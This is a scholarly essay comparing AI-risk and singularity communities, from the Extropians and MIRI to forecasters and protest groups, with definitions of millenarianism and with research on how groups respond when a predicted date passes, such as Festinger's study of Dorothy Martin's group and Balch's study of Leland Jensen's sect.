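# Sociology of Millenarian Movements Applied to AI Risk and Singularity Communities

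## The communities in question and the research applied to them

Millenarian movements are groups that expect a collective, imminent and total transformation of this world, for good or ill. The name comes from the Christian belief in a thousand-year reign of Christ on earth, but sociologists and historians also use it for groups with no religious doctrine. They study how such groups form and recruit, why members stay, where leaders get their authority, and how the groups respond when a predicted date passes and nothing happens. Since the late 2000s, a few scholars have asked the same questions about people who expect artificial intelligence to remake human life, or end it, within decades.

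Whether these communities resemble millenarian movements is a separate question from whether their forecasts about AI are true. The Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in 1844, were wrong, but a group that recruits and organises as they did could still be right about AI. The people in these communities belong to at least eight groups, which outsiders often treat as one, and they share a vocabulary that needs defining first.

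### Singularity, AGI, timelines and P(doom)

*Singularity* is the oldest of the terms. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with his late colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to lead to a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) distinguishes this loose idea from the more specific prediction that people now often mean by the word. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for that prediction in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means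 to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

*AGI* stands for artificial general intelligence. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following the Guardian, defines it as AI that can replace people at most cognitive tasks. In the same article, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, remarks that the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general. Some forecasters have therefore switched to their own milestones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has one milestone for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group now places a third milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", between these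 two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. People who disagree about when "AGI" will come may therefore be predicting different events.

In this vocabulary, a *timeline* is a forecast of when such a milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters state it as a probability. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with moving the forecast earlier but put the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

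*P(doom)*, written in the notation of probability theory, is a person's stated chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Wennerberg (2026), in the sceptical personal essay *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two such estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that misbehaving AI stops people from going about their lives normally within a single year at "maybe 20%". His estimate includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war. Although it is higher and covers a shorter period, it includes a much broader set of outcomes, so it does not show that Shlegeris considers extinction more likely than Hubinger does.

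### The groups

The Extropians organised first. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow started a magazine, *Extropy* (an invented opposite of *entropy*), and then an institute. They advocated boundless expansion and self-transformation through technology, with a libertarian politics that More later softened. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met some of them in a crowded apartment in Culver City, including computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine had several thousand subscribers. Bostrom, who knew the community, thinks the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences because many people first encountered these ideas there. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) comes from a two-week debate among list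 members about what a singularity would involve, which began with whether people could understand their posthuman successors. Vinge himself joined in.

Some subscribers wanted less debate. In April 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) used *LIST* to announce a separate mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wished to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". His charter ruled out discussion of whether such a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of ethics. Every applicant needed his approval. He thought the movement had plenty of brains but little money, so he expected to relax the test of "dedication to the Singularity" for any millionaire who showed an interest. He also wrote that he had no authority over other Singularitarians and that his only job was to guess who was one.

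A year later Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI states that its founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead quotes a founding mission to "help humanity prepare" for machines that surpass people. The 1999 charter supports MIRI's less flattering account. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, later known as *alignment*. It now holds that the default outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved alignment.

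Followers of Ray Kurzweil took the word *singularity* in the other direction. Kurzweil, an American inventor, extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing power and expects humans and computers to merge around 2045, bringing abundance and long life. He has never needed an organisation of believers to spread this idea. His public consists of readers, conference audiences and the customers of Singularity University, a business-education venture he co-founded. Both wings once took part in the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute ran annually from 2006 to 2012. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute then sold the summit to Singularity University and dropped "Singularity" from its own name.

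The rationalist community grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. He wrote them as part of MIRI's effort to build a field, and they led to the website LessWrong. Its regulars share an interest in reasoning better, and a person can take part for years without working on AI or expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health, and only part of the movement works on AI. That part has funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million, and Effective Altruism Funds, a smaller donor pool, had given it more than $670,000. These grants show a working relationship between EA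 and MIRI, but they are weak evidence of shared beliefs, since a donor may fund research into a danger it considers unlikely.

Safety staff at the AI companies, including Hubinger, try to make their employers' models controllable. Many share MIRI's fear to some degree while helping to build the technology that MIRI wants halted. Wennerberg finds this very strange and interprets their calm, technical prose as a refusal to feel what they claim to believe. This impression comes from reading public posts, which are weak evidence of how these people talk or live in private.

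The AI Futures Project's forecasters overlap with the company staff, since Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 his team published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate their own development and, in one ending, destroy humanity. Kokotajlo and Lifland also posted half of it on the EA Forum, cautioning that they were "highly uncertain". By November 2026 the group was calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

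The protest groups include PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in training the most powerful models, and StopAI, which demands more and takes greater risks. Police have arrested StopAI members who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some members lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland to join the campaign. Wennerberg admires their sincerity but is less impressed by their composure, and also reports infighting and splinter groups. The campaigns against data centres are separate, and their supporters tend to worry about immediate harms and to regard talk of extinction as hype. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked, at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why the two camps stayed apart.

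One person can appear under several of these headings. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, a writer who is evidently More names both Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the Extropians. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to rid the subject of the "cultishness" that critics saw in its early gatherings, and Yudkowsky founded MIRI and inspired LessWrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but by 2025 he wanted nobody to build it, so his history alone can support opposite claims about what "the singularity people" believe. Researchers therefore have to specify the group, and often the year, for any finding about recruitment, leadership or failed date predictions.

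| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | More and Morrow launch *Extropy*, then the Extropy Institute | Bostrom |
| 1993 | Vinge gives superhuman intelligence thirty years | Bostrom |
| 1998 | Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association | Bostrom |
| April 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian mailing list | Yudkowsky |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute | MIRI |
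| 2006–2012 | Yudkowsky's posts lead to LessWrong | MIRI |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | MIRI |
| 2020 | MIRI's leaders grow pessimistic that alignment research will succeed in time | MIRI |
| 2023 | After the success of ChatGPT, MIRI turns to the general public | MIRI |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's team publishes *AI 2027* | HotNews.ro |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI |
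| December 2025 | The AI Futures Project pushes its date for fully automated coding back by about three to five years | AI Futures Project |
| November 2026 | The same group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

### What researchers have to go on

Researchers who study millenarian movements rely mainly on four kinds of evidence. In participant observation, a researcher joins a group or sits among its members and sees what they do as well as what they say they believe. Archives preserve what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. Surveys record who the members are and what they believe, and membership counts show whether a group grew or shrank after an event such as a failed prediction.

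For the AI communities, the archives are by far the richest of the four. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes 256,000 messages from twenty years searchable, and its maker mentions using it to explore which old predictions turned out correct. Such a collection is strong evidence of what people said on a given day, but weaker evidence of what the typical subscriber thought, because a few people write most of the posts on any mailing list. Histories by insiders need even more caution. Bostrom helped found one of the organisations he describes, and MIRI presents its past as the path to what it now calls an "emergency".

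Surveys of these communities rely on self-selected respondents. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, the average age was 28, and 84.2% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but nobody knows how far the readers who skipped the survey differ. Membership counts hardly exist outside transhumanism, where Bostrom reports that the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2005. LessWrong and "AI safety" have no membership rolls, so a researcher cannot simply count who left after a forecast failed.

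Four scholars account for much of the work that applies millenarian research to AI:

- Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, coined "apocalyptic AI" for the hopes that he found in books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and compared them with Jewish and Christian apocalypses.
- James Hughes, a sociologist and former secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, places the Singularitarians in a long history of millennial politics.
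- Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, surveys the field for a reference dictionary and uses "millenarianism" in an openly loose sense.
- Beth Singler, an anthropologist, reads hope and despair about AI as forms of anxiety.

Of these four, Singler comes closest to fieldwork on the communities. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain and followed LessWrong discussions without posting. The rest of the work is mostly interpretation of texts, which can show that two sets of ideas are similar but reveals little about how people joined, what they gave up to belong or why they left. The texts are also old. Crockford's entry, for instance, was published almost two years before ChatGPT appeared and deals with Kurzweil, Moravec and Bostrom. This literature largely omits the company safety teams, forecasters and protesters who dominate the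 debate in 2026.

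## What counts as a millenarian movement, and whether AI communities qualify

Most definitions of millenarianism go back to the historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary Christian movements of the Middle Ages and the Reformation. Cohn held that millenarians expect a salvation with five marks, which Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, takes as her starting point:

- *Collective*: the faithful receive it as a group.
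- *Terrestrial*: it happens on this earth and not in a heaven elsewhere.
- *Imminent*: it will come soon, and suddenly.
- *Total*: it transforms life completely and leaves it perfect, where a reformer would settle for better.
- *Miraculous*: supernatural agencies bring it about.

The fifth mark appears in two wordings. The one Wessinger quotes requires believers to "consciously" regard the agencies as supernatural, so whether a movement meets it depends on the believers' own view. In the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*, supernatural agencies need only accomplish the salvation or help with it, so an outsider could apply the mark even if the believers objected.

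Talmon (1968), in *Millenarism*, defined millenarian movements as religious movements that expect "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation", where *ultimate* means irrevocable. Her definition doesn't mention miracles, but she wrote that followers believe history has a fixed plan and expect the change to come "miraculously from above". She also noted two variations that matter for AI. Most movements expect a catastrophe followed by redemption, but a few expect only one of the two. The typical movement is loose and short-lived, with a tight core of leaders and a large, ill-defined following, but some form closed sects. She regarded secular revolutionaries as closely related to millenarians, with an ideology of a "semireligious character".

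Wessinger, a scholar of religion, came to the subject through Annie Besant, a British socialist who became president of the Theosophical Society and announced the coming of a "World-Teacher". Besant believed in progress, which fitted poorly with the usual picture of a messiah arriving in a ruined world. Wessinger therefore distinguishes *catastrophic* millennialism, in which society declines until a superhuman agent destroys it and builds a new one, from *progressive* millennialism, in which people improve the world by following a divine or superhuman plan. Progressive movements can also be deadly, and one of her examples is Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved.

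Wessinger's definition is looser than Cohn's. Salvation may be heavenly and need not be quite total, and its agent need only be superhuman, not supernatural. *New Religious Movements* explains the last change by noting that members of UFO religions expect extraterrestrials to transform the world by natural laws, a belief that "supernatural" misdescribes. Wessinger also treats imminence more loosely. She accepts as millennial a Korean movement, the Rectified Confucian Way, which teaches that its golden age began in 1988 and will emerge gradually as children learn Confucian etiquette at camps.

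The folklorist Daniel Wojcik added the type that looks most like AI activism. Wojcik (2013), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, describes people who predict imminent destruction but hold that believers can prevent or delay it through "specific spiritual or ritual actions". If they also expect those actions to redeem the world, he calls this avertive *millennialism*. Around 1990, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American new religious movement, chanted "decrees" to hold off nuclear war. Lobbying a government for a treaty falls outside Wojcik's definition because it is neither spiritual nor ritual. Wessinger uses the term more widely, applying it to the Nazis, who believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. Her usage includes violence, so it is hard to see why it would exclude petitions.

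### Four AI groups against the criteria

The table applies Cohn's criteria to four groups and adds three questions that the definitions leave partly open. The entries for the protest groups are based on their campaign aims, which are weak evidence of what individual members believe.

| Criterion | Kurzweil-style singularity believers | Those who expect near-certain extinction | Safety researchers who give a modest probability | Protest groups |
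|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes | Yes, everyone dies | Yes | Yes |
| Terrestrial | Yes, then beyond the earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imminent | Around 2045, by steady acceleration | Soon, often with no date | Possibly soon | Soon, unless governments act |
| Total | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it happens | Yes, if it happens |
| Miraculous | No for Cohn; arguable for Wessinger | No | No | No |
| Does it save anyone? | Yes: abundance and long life | No | Perhaps, if the technology goes well | No; the aim is to prevent a disaster |
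| Do they expect it? | Yes | Yes | Not the catastrophe | Conditionally |
| Are they a movement? | Barely: readers and customers | Partly: an institute and its public | Barely: a profession spread over rival employers | Yes |
| Nearest type | Progressive | Apocalyptic, with no golden age | None | Avertive, in the wide sense |

None of the four groups qualifies as millenarian if Cohn's fifth mark, that salvation be miraculous, is required. Without that requirement, the Kurzweil group has the best claim. Three of the other marks hardly help to separate the groups, because any claim about the fate of the whole planet is collective, terrestrial and total. An astronomer's prediction of an asteroid impact would meet all three. Whether a group qualifies therefore depends on whether it expects a miracle, whether it expects salvation, how strong the expectation is and what kind of group it is.

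### Miracles and mechanisms

None of the four groups attributes the change to a supernatural agency. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a causal claim, and critics attack it as they would any other. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017, in an essay that Crockford summarises, that no intelligence is general, that a mind works only within a body, an environment and a culture, and that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep machine progress roughly linear. One step in the argument was that each AI system can do only the task its makers designed it for. That step has aged badly, which is itself a sign that the dispute concerns facts. Nobody could have discovered in the same way that the decrees of the Church Universal and Triumphant had failed, since every year without a nuclear war was consistent with their working. (How to test a forecast that comes as a probability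 is a harder problem, and a separate one.)

Wessinger's term "superhuman" is harder to apply to the AI communities. A superintelligence is superhuman by definition, but it differs from the superhuman agents in her examples, which are gods, spiritual masters and extraterrestrials. Believers think these agents already exist, reveal themselves to chosen people and have a plan that the faithful can serve. A superintelligence does not yet exist and sends no revelations, and in the extinction scenarios it wants nothing from human beings. The shared word is therefore weak evidence that the AI communities fit her definition.

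Kurzweil comes closer to Wessinger's meaning. According to Crockford, he divides cosmic history into six epochs, puts the singularity at the end of the fifth, and presents it as the destiny of the universe, which will itself become intelligent. This amounts to a plan for history without a planner. Measurements of computer chips can test his extrapolations of computing power, but not his claim that the universe has a destiny. His followers may accept the extrapolations and ignore the cosmology, so a researcher would have to ask them whether they do.

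### Extinction, salvation and a 10% chance

Every definition above involves some form of salvation, which human extinction rules out. Taylor, writing about environmental forecasts, observes that apocalyptic thought has usually promised a better existence after the cataclysm, at least for survivors, while its science-based versions increasingly project only a bleak future. Talmon allowed for doom without redemption, but this meant counting as millenarian some movements that don't meet her own definition. It is clearer to call beliefs of this kind apocalyptic. *Apocalypticism* (2021), from CenSAMM, the research centre that produces the dictionary in which Crockford writes, defines the term in its popular sense as belief in the likely or impending destruction of the world, increasingly in secular contexts. People who think superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone are apocalyptic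 in this sense but not millenarian.

A supporter of the halt that MIRI wants who hopes only to stay alive does not fit Wojcik's avertive millennialism. But the halt leaves open a future in which a safe superintelligence arrives later, and a supporter who expects that future to be a golden age does fit the pattern, except that the ritual is missing.

Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list was close to the progressive type, but his later prediction of extinction is catastrophic. Other groups have made the same shift. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, moved from a progressive New Age hope to catastrophic expectations as it met opposition from anticult campaigners and adopted Eastern Orthodox Christianity. Wessinger also links rising catastrophic expectations to a sense of persecution. Yudkowsky changed his view because he was worried about alignment, so his shift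 resembles this pattern but has a different cause.

The safety researchers' beliefs about catastrophe do not qualify as millenarian. Talmon's millenarians believed that the end was preordained and drew "inner certainty" from knowing it. People can guard against a catastrophe without expecting it, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% leaves survival as the likelier outcome.

Researchers' views about the remaining 90% also matter. A researcher who gives extinction 10% and an AI-made age of abundance most of the rest does expect a total transformation, and soon. Another who gives extinction the same 10% may think that AI will otherwise turn out to be an ordinary technology, so P(doom) alone is not enough to identify a millenarian. These researchers' working lives do resemble what the Japan scholar Jacqueline Stone, whom Wessinger cites, calls "managed millennialism", in which members believe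 that salvation will come "soon enough that individual members' efforts make a difference", but not so soon that it disrupts jobs and families. The two are alike only in timing, and that would be a poor basis for calling a safety team millenarian, since most people who work towards a distant goal think about time in much this way.

### Whether a network is a movement

A scattered group can still be a millenarian movement. Wessinger writes that millennial movements may be "widely diffuse", and *New Religious Movements* gives the example of Christian Identity, a white supremacist current in which many people predict the coming transition but there is no single prophet for the whole. A movement also doesn't need a messiah. However, Talmon's loose type does have a cohesive core of leaders and ardent believers. Kurzweil's public lacks such a core, and buying a book or a course commits a person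 to very little.

The protest groups have the commitment, as the arrests of StopAI members show, but they offer only the prevention of a disaster, not a paradise. Millenarian belief is strongest in the least organised group and weakest among the protesters, who are the most organised. Critics who describe a complete millenarian movement around AI tend to combine the two groups.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) proposes that most millenarian scenarios pass through six stages (a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a divine or supernatural intervention and a utopia) and applies all six to AI "doomers". The prophecy, that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, is the hope of Kurzweil and Moravec, while the threat to survival is the one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe. Some individuals may well hold both beliefs, but the essay does not establish that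 any group of doomers does. Thelot also infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Their similarity to millenarian scenarios cannot support that conclusion, because a true warning of a global disaster would have much the same plot as a false one.

### How four scholars classify the groups

Crockford, Geraci, Hughes and Singler reach different classifications, partly because they looked at different material.

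Crockford uses published texts to classify the optimists as *postmillennialists*, after the Christian belief that people will build the kingdom of God by their own efforts before Christ returns, and the pessimists as apocalyptic. Wessinger's progressive type generalises postmillennialism, so the two agree on the optimists. But Crockford's general definition requires sudden change, whereas her postmillennialists act gradually, and Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves are not clearly sudden or gradual. She also includes Bostrom, although she reports that he rejects predictions of a singularity and is interested only in machine superintelligence.

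In Crockford's account of "apocalyptic AI", Geraci compares Kurzweil and Moravec's ideas to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, a bad old world gives way to a perfect new one in which people have purified or glorified bodies. Geraci notes that in the AI version, the present world is ignorant and inadequate rather than evil, and evolution takes the place of God. He has also called transhumanism a "new religious system". The parallels are close enough to be interesting, but they concern a few authors and do not extend to MIRI, whose forecast does not include glorified bodies.

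Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, treats some transhumanist groups as more millennialist than others. He describes the World Transhumanist Association as "less millennialist" than the Extropians, and the Singularitarians as a "millennialist spinoff sect" that outflanked the association. He reports that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did. He also thinks most Singularitarians had a "Left Behind" expectation, after the novels about the Rapture, that well-connected technologists like themselves would be among the lucky ones to merge with the machines. If so, the salvation they expect is collective in Cohn's sense, because the faithful share it.

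Hughes's use of the word "sect" calls for some caution, because he was an officer of the association that looks sober in this comparison. He does quote the defence, a list of ways in which the Singularity differs from the Rapture that someone, presumably a Singularitarian, had added to Wikipedia. The list includes naturalism, uncertainty of outcome, dependence on human action and "no insider privilege". Naturalism bears directly on Cohn's fifth mark, and uncertainty of outcome on whether a probability counts as an expectation. "No insider privilege" contradicts Hughes's "Left Behind" reading, and only a survey of what Singularitarians expected for themselves and for others could settle the disagreement. Some believers accept the comparison with the Rapture more cheerfully. Kurzweil put a picture of himself as an End Times street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*.

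Hughes (2008) uses a stricter definition, in which a movement expects this world to be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and a redeemer to raise up the righteous. Singularitarians would meet it only if the AI counts as the redeemer. His interest was psychological, and he treated millennial thinking as a bias in how people judge catastrophic risks.

At the transhumanist conference Singler attended, 50 to 60 people discussed how technology might end suffering and death. She classed the conference as "existential hope" and the LessWrong discussions as "existential despair", and she calls both apocalyptic, in the old sense that includes hopes of a perfect world. Because her categories sort people by how they feel about the future, they can include both a cheerful transhumanist and a frightened rationalist, which Cohn's criteria cannot easily do. However, they don't determine whether either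 belongs to a millenarian movement.

### The objection from climate and nuclear activism

If the definition no longer requires a miracle or salvation, it is hard to exclude climate and nuclear activists, and Crockford (2021) includes them. *Environmental Millenarianism* treats environmental fears under the same heading and in the same dictionary as AI. It also records evidence that ExxonMobil knew as early as 1977 that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. Since the label covers a prediction that an oil company's own staff found credible, it cannot be a mark of irrationality. CenSAMM's own page, also titled *Environmental Millenarianism*, goes further and calls scientific prediction "a form of prophecy", a usage that would also cover weather forecasting.

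Thelot's template is also too broad. Its secular example of the "divine or supernatural intervention" stage is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If that counts, almost any emergency with a successful response is millenarian.

Defenders of the broad usage can reply that religious and secular apocalyptic ideas did overlap historically. *The Death Wish of Humanity* (Vox, 2010) traces religious and scientific apocalyptic ideas in the United States from 1859 and finds that they developed alongside each other and, after the Second World War, both came to focus on nuclear war and environmental destruction. *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era* (Wojcik, 2012) calls the Marxist promise of world revolution an explicit form of secularised millenarianism. Restoring Cohn's requirement of supernatural agencies would exclude Marxism along with AI communities,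 and many scholars of the subject would find that definition too narrow.

But apocalyptic language is weak evidence of religious belief, because a speaker can use it only as a metaphor. Flannery, in *Why We Must Stop Saying "Climate Apocalypse"*, describes the apocalyptic framework as a useful metaphor for climate change because it conveys the scale of what most scientists expect. *Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* suggests studying only those secular thinkers who explicitly mention religious apocalyptic thought and its appeal, which would reduce guesswork about what people believe. This rule would include the Mormon Transhumanist Association and the futurist John Smart, who often remarks on how his own scenario resembles religious writing about the end times. It would exclude most safety researchers and, judging by their campaign aims, the protest groups.

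That restriction suits a historian tracing where an idea came from. It is less useful to a sociologist studying how people join a group, why they stay or what they do when a predicted date passes, because a group can behave like the Millerites without having read Revelation. For those questions, the climate and nuclear campaigns are worth including in the comparison, as are the earlier ones over population, oil and the Y2K computer bug. Like AI groups, these campaigns predicted disaster by natural causes and asked people to act in time. A trait that AI groups share with them therefore probably comes from organising around a feared catastrophe, while a trait that AI groups share only with religious millenarians needs another explanation.

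## What happens to a group when its predicted date passes

Research on *failed prophecy*, meaning a dated prediction that matters to a group and does not come true, mostly starts from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In it, the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that committed believers grow more convinced after such a failure and try harder to win converts. Later researchers soon doubted the claim about converts, but many kept the idea that groups usually survive. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, has challenged the book in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and the idea that groups usually survive in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025).

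Belief in the prediction, trust in the person who made it, the group itself, and its efforts to recruit can all outlast a missed date, but some may last when others don't. Much of the disagreement about failed predictions comes from treating one of these as evidence of another.

### The flood of 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, which she took down by "automatic writing", letting some other force guide her hand. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult in East Lansing. The three psychologists said they had found Martin through a newspaper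 story. They and several paid observers then joined the group, pretending to believe.

They had a theory to test. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, or of acting against a belief, and people try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prediction cannot easily take the sacrifice back, and cannot deny that the date has passed. It is easier to explain the failure away and look for people who accept the explanation, since every convert makes it seem more likely to be true. The psychologists therefore expected stronger conviction and more recruiting, but only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list:

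- Members believe the prediction with deep conviction.
- They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough to fail clearly.
- Undeniable evidence shows that it did fail.
- Members have the support of fellow believers.

Few of the people around Martin met the first two conditions. Of the 33 who came to meetings in East Lansing, Festinger and his co-authors classed eight as heavily committed and eighteen as hardly members at all. The committed ones who gathered at Martin's house waited through the night of 20 December for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning she wrote down the "Christmas message", which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now rang the newspapers themselves. The researchers took this as the burst of recruiting they had predicted, and suggested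 that the same mechanism might explain the zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion.

### Two groups in fallout shelters

In 1962 Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal church that they called the True Word, whose prophet, "Mrs Shepard", had led members to expect a nuclear attack. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 103 of the 135 people who entered fallout shelters stayed underground for 42 days, until Shepard told them to come out. According to *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985), she asked at a church meeting a few hours later whether they had had victory, and they answered in unison that they had. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. But they did not try to convert anyone, even with the press watching.

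Kelly cites this case as a failure of both halves of Festinger's prediction, that members would keep their faith and that they would try to recruit others. The other two accounts support him only on the second half, because both describe members who kept their faith but didn't recruit.

Hardyck and Braden proposed two reasons for that. Outsiders had mocked Martin's followers far more than they mocked the True Word, so Martin's followers had more need to justify themselves. And the True Word was a close community with a settled doctrine, so its members could get all the reassurance they wanted from each other. The second reason changes Festinger's fifth condition, that believers need some support to keep their faith, by adding that believers with plenty of support don't need converts. However, Hardyck and Braden proposed both reasons after seeing the result, so testing them required a new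 case.

The sociologist Robert Balch and two co-authors studied the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a splinter group of the Baha'i faith in Missoula, Montana. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had gathered his first followers in prison while serving a sentence for molesting a fifteen-year-old patient. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. With Jensen's permission, Balch's team observed the group from about a month before the date, sat with believers in three of the shelters on the day, and interviewed 41 of his followers over the next six months. Hardyck and Braden had relied on interviews after the event, so their study was a much weaker test.

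Balch and colleagues judged that the sect met all five conditions. Members had gone into debt to build shelters, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. When no bombs fell, Jensen reset the date to 7 May and then suggested 22 or 23 May, but hardly anyone prepared for the new dates. About 80 people had come to the feast on the eve of the first date, including some who were only friends or relatives of believers. The next feast, on 16 May, drew 36, and one in late September drew 11. At the May feast Jensen told his followers to teach the faith as they never had before, but nobody took any of the books he had brought for them to hand out.

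Nevertheless, after six months only four people in the Missoula group had rejected Jensen's claim to be a figure promised in the Bible, although three of them had been central members. Elsewhere, everyone in Arkansas and nearly everyone in Colorado and Wyoming gave him up. Trust in Jensen survived mainly where believers lived near him and each other, even after the date had passed and while the group, for a time, did no recruiting.

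Balch's team thought the circumstances of the failure mattered more than the psychology of the believers. Martin's core followers were in one house and had an official explanation within hours. The True Word's leaders could use an intercom in the shelters to answer doubts as they arose. Jensen's people waited in scattered shelters or at home, heard his changing explanations by word of mouth, and did not meet as a group for seventeen days. By then they had begun to quarrel and drift away. The three groups differed in many other ways, and the account of Martin's group has since lost much of its credibility. But the observation about isolation has some support within Martin's group, where followers who faced the failure alone were the most likely to leave.

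### Groups that miss many dates

Balch and colleagues kept observing Jensen's sect and counted twenty predictions by 1995. Jensen made two of them, war in 1980 and a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. Neal Chase, a recruit from Wisconsin, made the other eighteen, most of them about a nuclear bomb in New York. The sect probably never had more than 200 members.

The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each date passed, they sent out press releases, sometimes as far as the Vatican, and urged members to recruit. After more than half a dozen failures, Chase claimed a perfect record. Their followers, however, had dismantled the shelters by 1986. On the eve of the comet's arrival they held a potluck dinner where nobody mentioned the comet, and the next morning they went to work. In the 1990s some members were telling newcomers to disregard Chase's dates. In 1996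 the researchers found only one member who still cared much about them, and he said he would leave if no war had come by 2000.

One reason for the difference may be that the leaders had publicly committed themselves to each date, while the followers were committing less and less. That would fit Festinger's second condition, so the later dates are not a fair test of his theory, though they do show that its conditions weaken with repetition. The followers also learned to make their excuses in advance. Before the comet was due, some said that God might be testing them, and others that Jensen was "only a man".

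As the predicted dates came to matter less to members, the sect became more bureaucratic. A twelve-person council met under formal rules of order, passed "laws" for members and argued over their private lives. Balch's team call this *goal displacement*, in which an organisation replaces its original aim with ones it can achieve. They found no evidence that the missed dates caused it directly. Former council members attributed it to the death of Jensen's wife, which made him think about who would carry on after him, and to a wish to keep people busy now that the predictions no longer did. More people left in the 1990s, but over doctrine and the council's intrusions.

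Jehovah's Witnesses are the best-known group to have had several predicted dates pass. *How Prophecy Succeeds* discusses four: 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt reviewed the Witnesses' record in 1970 and found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting. Richard Singelenberg reached the same conclusion in 1989 from a study of Dutch Witnesses after 1975. The organisation has nevertheless survived all four dates.

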